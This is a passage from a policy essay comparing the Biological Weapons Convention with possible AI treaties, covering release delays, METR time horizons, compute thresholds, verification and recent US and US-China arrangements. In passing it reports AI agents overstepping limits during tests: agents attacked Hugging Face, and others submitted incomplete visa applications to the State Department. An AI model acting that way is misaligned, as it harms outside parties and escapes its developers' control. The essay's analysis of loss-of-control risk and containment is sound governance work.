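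They suggest doing much of this while only the leading developers have a new capability. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading would be ineffective and oppressive, because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. But she thinks a delay is worth having if people use it. In biology, people could use the time to stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

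Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models when such a delay helps. Selected defenders get a model first, and everyone else gets it after τ years. The defenders gain a real head start only if they put protection in place before the public release and before a capable adversary finds a substitute. Suppose the defenders' average deployment time is 1/μ years and the adversary's average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. If both events are equally likely at any moment, the chance of a real head start is:

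μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95, or just over a year for the adversary, the formula gives these chances:

| Defenders' average deployment time | Release after 3 months | Release after 6 months | Release after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 4 months | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% |

The middle of the vendor's estimate for getting a fix into a company is four months. At that speed, extending a six-month delay to a year raises the chance from 65 to 74 per cent, while cutting deployment to one month raises it to 93 per cent. Faster patching would therefore help more than longer secrecy. The rates are assumed, however, and the formula leaves out the many defenders who are not selected. Commey points out that restricting a model can favour sophisticated attackers if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders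 do.

Some later proposals tie a model's release to how well society has prepared. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model could be acceptable to publish one year and unacceptable in another, depending on how much harm society could absorb. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a way to measure that capacity, which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an early attempt to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Without an established measure, a developer eager to publish would have plenty of room to claim that society was ready.

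The lag offers much less protection against loss of control. Toner excludes that risk from her argument, saying that people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. The harm can also come before the lag begins, as it did when agents running mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face.

### Where defence is weak

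How much prevention a government needs depends on how much harm its defences would stop. Suppose it will tolerate 5 per cent of the harm that would occur with no precautions. If defences stop 90 per cent of whatever gets past prevention, prevention has to stop only half of the harm, but if defences stop 20 per cent, prevention has to stop about 94 per cent.

Nobody can reliably measure how well defences against AI harm work, but they clearly differ by type of harm. Effective defences exist against hacking and fraud, though they are slow, and organisations can usually recover when they fail. Governments can therefore rely more on patching, authentication and backups, while briefly delaying the spread of the models most capable of hacking. A new pandemic could kill a great many people before a vaccine was ready, which justifies stricter control of the few AI capabilities that would help someone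 start a pandemic.

Prevention also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a bottleneck. This history is a strong argument against policing every copy of a published model, but a weaker one against controls on the chips used for frontier training.

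Governments can pursue both prevention and defence. An AI agreement could leave room for protective work, as the BWC does. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI at the source, not replace them.

Loss of control needs the most prevention, because the defences are unproven and a serious failure might be irreversible. A developer should have to show that it can contain and shut down a new model before giving the model tools and network access, even for a test.

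## The pace of change and the pace of treaties

Prevention depends on rules, which can go out of date before governments agree on them. The drafters of the BWC expected science to advance, so Article XII called for a conference five years after the treaty took effect to review how it was working, taking new science and technology into account. The parties have held nine of these conferences since 1980, usually about five years apart.

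The ninth review conference, in December 2022, gave the current working group seven subjects, from verification to scientific advice. It encouraged the group to finish, if possible, before the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth anniversary year (CBW Events, 2025). But when the group's December 2025 session closed, delegates were just starting page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). The parties' annual meeting, held days later, could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and it adopted its report on the first of three scheduled days, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

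Some of this delay comes from the need for consensus, and some from the little time scheduled for negotiation. By CBW Events' count, the working group will have had 60 working days for substantive negotiation in four years, or about three weeks a year. The parties' annual meeting in December 2026 will set the dates of the tenth review conference, due in 2027.

In August Ambassador Meyer, the group's chairman, said the group might need to find measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately. Otherwise, some decisions might have to wait for the eleventh conference in 2032, ten years after the parties created the group.

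### The falling cost of reading and writing DNA

Biotechnology has sometimes moved much faster than this. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome, which means reading the order of its chemical bases.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Average time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
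| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 33 months |

The price of synthesis, or making DNA to order, fell more slowly. A synthetic gene cost roughly $10 a base around 2000 and less than 10 cents by the late 2010s, so the price halved about every two and a half years.

The BWC needed no amendment to cover any of this, because its general-purpose criterion applies to an agent regardless of how it is made. The 1986 review conference confirmed that the ban covers artificially created agents, and the 1996 conference confirmed the same for the results of genome research.

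More detailed controls fell behind. The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, but it was voluntary, and officials took 13 years to revise it. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that the country finally had a national policy on screening. The delay may have done less harm than it could have, because laboratory work got easier much more slowly than DNA got cheaper.

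### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

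*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are around four months.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows how long a one-hour horizon would become over one five-year review interval if each doubling time held throughout, counting 2,000 hours as a year of full-time work.

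| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | One hour becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 9.3 | about 640 hours, or four months of full-time work |
| 131 days | 13.9 | about 16,000 hours, or 8 years |
| Four months | 15 | about 33,000 hours, or 16 years |
| 89 days | 20.5 | about 1.5 million hours, or 750 years |

The answer ranges from months to centuries depending on which past years the trend is based on, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend that far.

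METR states other limits. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained enough for a computer to score. The people it times lack the background knowledge a regular employee would have. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times; the rest are estimated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Lower estimates can also be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

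Outside checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doublings do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

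The measure also gives little information about models' judgement. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

These problems make it hard to predict what models will be able to do in 2032, but a five-year review cycle would still be too slow. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the models that delegates discussed at one conference would be a poor guide to those in use at the next. Experts also misjudge progress over much shorter periods. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

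### Purposes and numbers

If governments can't meet often enough to keep up with the technology, they can try to write rules that last. A rule can define what it covers by purpose, as the BWC does, or by something people can count or list, such as training compute or named chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held for hostile purposes, and it also lists chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the lists. The attack still violated the treaty, because the ban depends on purpose. In November 2019, the parties agreed to add agents of this kind to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

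Compute thresholds have aged faster. In December 2023, the negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed to presume that a general model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Very few models did then. By mid-2025, before the resulting duties applied, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A growing number of the models covered were unremarkable, yet the threshold missed R1, an important model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released by then. R1 rivalled one of OpenAI's best models in reasoning, but its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations.

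President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. His successor revoked the order, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure three years later. If training became three times more efficient each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 now, so a developer could reach that capability while staying well below the bill's threshold.

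Legislators can include provisions for updating a law, which help if somebody uses them in time. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and it can apply the same rules to a model that falls below the threshold. California's law on frontier developers requires officials to review its definitions every year.

Definitions by purpose can age quickly too if they depend on a list of purposes. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted systems mainly by intended use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT arrived 19 months later with no single intended use, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. The BWC avoids this problem because it does not list every hostile use of biology. But a similar rule against hostile uses of AI would not cover loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

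It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models need examination, and the harm they could cause to decide what happens next. Amodei proposes something like this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Models above an unspecified compute threshold would have to undergo outside tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would need to revise the threshold often, but probably not the list of harms.

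Amodei says Anthropic did not push for such rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a law might have imposed useless duties while missing the real dangers. He now thinks governments' early steps are at least a year behind. He runs a company that the rules would cover, so he has a stake in when they are adopted. But the dilemma he describes is real, and it is a reason to include procedures for updating a rule in the rule itself.

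### "Adoption is slower than capability"

A skeptic could reply that governments have more time than the METR trend implies, because organisations take years to make use of what AI can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside AI companies is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the horizon on real work is shorter and has grown more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to the claim that the horizon is shorter. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50 per cent horizon on such work would therefore be a few hours at most, far below the 16 hours or more that METR has measured for the best models on its own tasks.

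Naam's argument is persuasive for effects that depend on widespread use, such as changes in employment, and lawmakers probably have years to respond to many of those. The argument is much less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

Slow adoption does not protect against loss of control either, because AI developers use their own models, including unreleased ones, earlier and more heavily than anyone else. OpenAI's figure rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September.

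AI may also be shortening the time available. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders cannot properly check it.

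### Treaties made in a hurry

A treaty can take years rather than decades. Diplomats produced the text of the BWC in about three years, and it took another three to come into force. But at four months per doubling, even the first three years would allow nine doublings. The negotiators also saved time by leaving out inspections, and their successors still disagree about whether to add them.

Other fast agreements left out the hardest part as well. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had failed for years because the two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests legal. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of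 nuclear accidents but not to give anything up. It came into force a month later.

Treaty talks can be slow even in an emergency when the parties have to divide up something valuable. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began, but postponed the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled those rules, which members now aim to finish by May 2027.

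After a serious AI accident, governments could probably agree quickly to report incidents to one another. A verified limit on training would be harder to agree on, as with the underground tests and the vaccines, because it involves inspections and a valuable resource. If governments want to be able to adopt such a limit in an emergency, they need to work out the technical details and build the monitoring devices beforehand.

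### When AI speeds up biology

Advances in AI and biology are no longer independent of each other. At the August session, Meyer told delegates that "a gap may emerge" between what AI can do in biology and people's ability to govern it. The BWC, which works on a five-year cycle, therefore has to keep up with some of the advances in AI as well as those in biology.

Only some of that speed carries over. A model can generate a thousand designs in the time a laboratory takes to test one, but it does not make cells grow faster. Clinical trials and approvals are slower still. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he expects AI to overload regulators with new candidates unless they change their methods. If AI speeds up the design of dangerous agents more than the testing and approval of medicines, defences will fall further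 behind.

This also limits what we can learn from the BWC's first 50 years about its next 50. Practical laboratory skill was scarce throughout the first 50, but AI may eventually make it easier to acquire.

The working group's draft would shorten part of the cycle by having a scientific review group report to the parties every year, under a compromise that delegates provisionally accepted in August. At four months per doubling, AI's time horizon would double three times between reports, compared with 15 times between conferences. The parties would hear about new dangers much sooner, but they would still need consensus to act.

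## Hopeful and sceptical readings of the record

People who bring the BWC into arguments about AI usually cite the treaty as a whole rather than its individual features. Some cite it as proof that rivals can agree to restrain a dangerous technology, others as proof that such agreements fail. Most of the facts they rely on are right, so they disagree mainly about what follows from them.

### "Rivals have agreed before"

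In September 2025, campaigners presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The text does not mention biological weapons, but the organisers, led by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), cited the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a published explanation. They said that governments negotiated both treaties at the height of the Cold War, proving that cooperation is possible despite distrust and hostility.

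A reader replied publicly that the BWC was a poor example. It had no verification, President Nixon privately called it a "jackass treaty", and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme straight after signing. The organisers answered that they knew this history and that the call mentions verification and enforcement because of it. They suggested creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect AI companies, and said they would try to add a caveat.

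Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving in 1972. Within seven weeks of opening the BWC for signature, they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. The BWC is therefore evidence about what rivals can do when they are getting on better than usual.

Nixon's remark is a bigger problem for the organisers' argument than the Soviet cheating. It suggests that the American government signed because it had already renounced the weapons and thought it was giving up nothing more. The Soviet government gave up nothing either, because it kept its programme. The treaty is good evidence that rivals will sign a ban when neither expects to lose anything by it, but the signatories of the call want governments to accept limits that could make them lose a great deal.

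The BWC also lacks verification and enforcement, the two features the call's signatories insist on. The 1991 START treaty between the superpowers is a closer precedent, because it let each side inspect the other's nuclear forces. The treaty took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, whereas the call allowed about 15 months. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

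Another difficulty is that the signatories did not say where the lines should be. The organisers left that to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but gave examples of two kinds of line. Some would forbid people to use AI in certain ways, which resembles the BWC's rule about purpose. Others would forbid systems that behave in certain ways, such as copying themselves without permission or improving themselves. Readers soon pointed out that AI companies already use AI in much of their research, so a ban on self-improvement would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, a kind of problem the BWC's drafters did not face with their central rule.

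*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) makes a different hopeful argument, that governments make rules when people fear an extreme risk. It counts the BWC as an example and credits pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations. The BWC supports this argument in one respect, because governments adopted it without a biological catastrophe to prompt them. But fear can lead governments to discuss a weapon without determining what they will give up. The public also feared nerve gas, and Nixon kept a stock of it for retaliation.

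### Precedents in treaty drafts

Some campaigners have even drafted a treaty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented one by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. He listed the biological and chemical weapons conventions as precedents, along with nuclear agreements and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against gases that damage the ozone layer.

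Scher draws a weaker conclusion from these precedents than the organisers of the call do. He uses them to show that an AI treaty is not an absurd idea, and tells his audience not to conclude that it would be easy or normal. The BWC can support this weaker conclusion, since one example refutes the claim that governments never ban a whole class of technology.

Scher also names several differences that make AI harder to govern. Private companies develop it, it becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous, and people do not yet fear it as they fear germs or nuclear weapons. It is also a much bigger business. Scher compares the market for ozone-damaging gases, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares a market's size with a company's share value. His own rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

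He thinks AI is easier to restrain than biological weapons in one respect, because a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too, so nobody would gain by having it. But this restrains governments only if they believe it before they build one.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. The BWC's Article IV places the same duty on governments for biological weapons. Most of the rest deals with problems that the BWC left open:

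| Weakness of the BWC | Provision in the draft AI treaty |
|---|---|
| It has no inspectors | A new agency would monitor chips and could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours |
| Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation | A majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection, with no vetoes |
| The parties decide by consensus | The agency's head could change a compute limit at once for 30 days, and the council could then keep the change by majority vote |
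| It provides no agreed penalty for a violation | The council could call for sanctions, and parties could use sabotage or military force as a last resort |

The annotations describe precedents in other treaties for many of these provisions. But a provision in a treaty may not work in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no party did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The right to attack a violator has no counterpart in either that convention or the BWC. As such a draft improves on the BWC, the BWC's wide membership becomes weaker evidence of how many governments would sign the draft.

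### The BWC as a warning

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, read the same treaty, the BWC, as a warning. They compare it with the IAEA, the START treaties, the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that inspection has been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies and that its absence undermined the BWC. They expect any international agreement on AI to need effective verification because AI may have great strategic value.

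Wasil and colleagues' own cases support a narrower conclusion. Every arrangement they describe had a violation or an alleged one, including three where inspectors had a role. Iran worked on a secret nuclear programme despite the IAEA, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention, and Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START. This sample cannot show that agreements hold with inspectors and fail without them. Nor does it show that inspections are useless, because Wasil and colleagues looked for non-compliance in each case.

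The cases differ more in what happened after a violation came to light. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's programme in 2002. But the IAEA could then send inspectors, confirm that Iran had broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme in return for having them lifted. When a defector exposed the Soviet biological programme in 1989, Britain and the United States had no inspectorate and had to press Moscow themselves.

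There is therefore stronger evidence that inspectors help governments confirm and respond to violations than that they prevent them. This help would still be very useful for AI if governments respond soon enough. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's nuclear programme and the deal, while a training run can finish in weeks.

The claim that AI agreements need verification also depends on AI's strategic value, which the biological case cannot establish. The claim is convincing when an agreement limits something governments badly want, but less so when it limits something they do not, such as letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons.

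### Amending the treaties that exist

James Lewis, the CEPA writer who says that AI is not a weapon, reaches a different conclusion than either camp. He argues that if AI mainly changes other weapons, governments should amend their existing agreements on those weapons and do not need a new treaty on AI.

The BWC already bans biological agents designed with AI, so it does not need amending to cover them. The treaty lacks verification, and proposing it as an amendment would not make the parties any more willing to accept it. They have never amended the BWC. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, and then binds only those that have accepted it.

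Lewis's approach suits harms that an existing treaty covers, such as state use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It would also avoid years of argument over how to define AI. But it would do little about loss of control, because there is no arms treaty on that subject to amend.

### Two arguments from the easier case

Sceptics say that biological weapons should have been easy to restrain, and that because restraint half-failed there, it will do worse in AI. Optimists say that restraint should have been hard in biology but mostly succeeded, so it could do better in AI.

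| | Sceptical argument | Hopeful argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in biology | The weapons had little military value, so giving them up was cheap | Laboratories were dispersed and easy to hide, so cheating was easy |
| What happened anyway | Governments never agreed on verification, and a major party cheated | Few governments had the weapons, and known use was very rare |
| How AI differs | It is far more valuable | Frontier training needs scarce chips and large sites |
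| Conclusion | Restraint will be harder | Restraint could be easier |

An argument like this works only if one case is easier in every respect that matters, or if the ways it is harder are too minor to change the result. Biology was easier to govern than AI because governments gave up something less valuable, which the optimist leaves out, but harder because rivals were less able to see what those governments were doing, which the sceptic leaves out.

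Each argument also weakens the other. If governments stayed out of biological weapons because the weapons were of little use, few were tempted to cheat, and the optimist cannot claim that a norm stopped them even though cheating was easy. The sceptic cannot assume that talks on counting chips would fail as the biological verification talks did, if those failed largely because nobody can check a laboratory without exposing its secrets.

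A simple model shows how value and visibility combine. Suppose a government gains v by cheating if nobody notices, and loses L if others catch it, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays on average when:

v(1 − d) > Ld, or equivalently d < v/(v + L)

Suppose L, the loss to a government caught cheating, is 20 units. If a biological weapon is worth 2 units, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 2/22, or about 9 per cent. If a forbidden AI system is worth 50, the chance has to exceed 50/70, or about 71 per cent. The sceptic is therefore right that AI needs much better detection, though it may be available, as the optimist argues, because a site with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide. For a site with 1,000 chips, the chance of detection is probably well below 71 per cent, and in this example a government would cheat.

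The invented numbers can't settle which side is right, but they show why the answer depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. While such a system needs a huge cluster, its visibility might offset the high value that worries sceptics. Once it fits in an ordinary building, AI would have both that high value and the poor visibility that was a problem for the BWC.

Several other differences affect the comparison. For example, there are few frontier developers, which makes agreement easier, but published weights cannot be recalled, which makes an agreement less effective. A single difference, such as a large military advantage from cheating, could outweigh all the others, so counting the differences on each side would not settle the matter.

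### How far the record should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much the biological record should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds they started with by a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a ban on a dangerous kind of AI has an even chance of holding, or odds of 1 to 1, and then learns that most governments did not pursue biological weapons. If that record is three times as likely in a world where such bans generally hold as in one where they generally fail, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance.

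But if biological weapons were of little use, most governments would not have pursued them in either world. The ratio might then be only 1.1, which would make the odds 1.1 to 1 and raise the chance from 50 per cent to 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent.

Someone unsure which explanation is right can average the two. The percentages in the middle columns are invented to give those ratios.

| Explanation of the record | Chance of the record if bans generally hold | Chance of the record if they generally fail | Ratio | 50 per cent becomes |
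|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban made the difference | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Low utility explains it either way | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Each explanation is equally likely | 74% | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Low utility is 80 per cent likely | 82% | 68% | 1.2 | 55% |

The historical evidence favours the low utility of biological weapons as the main explanation, although the norm against them helped to keep their utility low. A reasonable estimate is therefore nearer to 55 per cent than to 75.

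The same caution applies to evidence against bans. If Soviet cheating were three times as likely in a world where bans generally fail as in one where they generally work, it would reduce an even chance that bans work to 25 per cent. But biological work was easy to hide, and a government as distrustful as the Soviet one might well have cheated in either world. If cheating were 0.9 times as likely in a world where bans work as in one where they fail, the chance would fall only to 47 per cent. Most of the BWC's force as evidence, for either reading, comes from treating a result that had special causes as typical.

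Adding more precedents strengthens the case less than it seems to. If Scher's four examples each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent, together they would raise an even chance to about 84 per cent. But they are not independent, because many of the same governments negotiated all of them and later treaties borrowed from earlier ones. Campaigners also tend to choose treaties that had some success, while the record includes failures missing from Scher's list, such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

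### Use, possession and proof

Some of the disagreement about the BWC is over what it means for a ban to hold. It could mean that nobody uses the weapon, that nobody has it, or that governments can prove to one another that they do not have it.

Judged by use, the biological weapons ban has done very well, since known use has been very rare. Judged by possession, its record is mixed, because most parties seem to have complied but the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Judged by proof, it has failed, because the parties never agreed on a way to verify compliance. Optimists usually judge the treaty by use and sceptics by possession or proof, so they can agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

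For AI, the right standard depends on the harm. Non-use may be enough for some military applications. If armed forces have software that can launch an attack but always leave the decision to a person, they avoid the main danger for as long as they keep to that rule. Rivals who fear a surprise attack would also want proof of compliance.

Non-use is too weak a standard for loss of control. It is the standard by which the BWC looks best, but the one that matters least for this risk. A stock of germs in a locked store does no harm unless somebody releases it or it leaks, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. An AI agent, however, can cause harm during a test, before anyone has decided to use it for anything, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Preventing that requires developers not to build such a system, or to contain it reliably if they do.

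Proof of compliance matters most when one violation could do irreversible harm. If a single uncontrolled AI system could be catastrophic, a treaty might fail even if 188 of its 189 parties obeyed it.

### The American accord

In the second half of 2026, governments and companies made two arrangements that people may soon cite alongside the BWC. One is the White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of control: internal safeguards on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time".

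The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

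The accord goes further than the BWC in one respect, since the BWC has never had outside auditors. But the companies will hire the auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for a bad report. It also covers only six companies, all American. Because it concerns how they control their models rather than which models they build, it resembles a laboratory safety code more than a disarmament treaty.

Voluntary commitments can still acquire some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that they can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The government may also add requirements. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, said in October that the task force was considering making incident reports mandatory, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. MeriTalk's *AI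 Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him warning developers whose products hack websites that "you are responsible". The task force has until about 1 February to make its recommendations.

The accord has also shown that companies might break competition law by agreeing to hold back a product, a risk that governments do not face when they agree to give up biological weapons. Both sides tend to overlook this difference. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies may therefore need a government to permit or order joint restraint.

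### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The second arrangement, a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September, is closer to a treaty because it involves states. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

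Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should be involved in military decisions, but it is still unclear which ones. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first refers to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The second wording would leave smaller operations to machines. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke of working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

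This understanding is like the BWC in that the rule is easy to state, neither side can check the other, and neither seems to think it is giving up much. Bessent, for example, told an interviewer that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. The understanding supports the modest claim that rivals can agree on a limit when they give up little by accepting it. Two governments would probably announce such an understanding whether or not they were ready to accept limits that made them give up more, so it is little evidence either way about whether they are.

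The two governments have moved further apart in the areas where they compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. China also wants a larger role in writing global rules for AI, while Trump opposes such rules, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

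The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would remove the doubt about which military decisions it covers. An agreement to let each side count the other's chips would be much stronger evidence for the hopeful reading, because both governments would have to give up some secrecy to carry it out.
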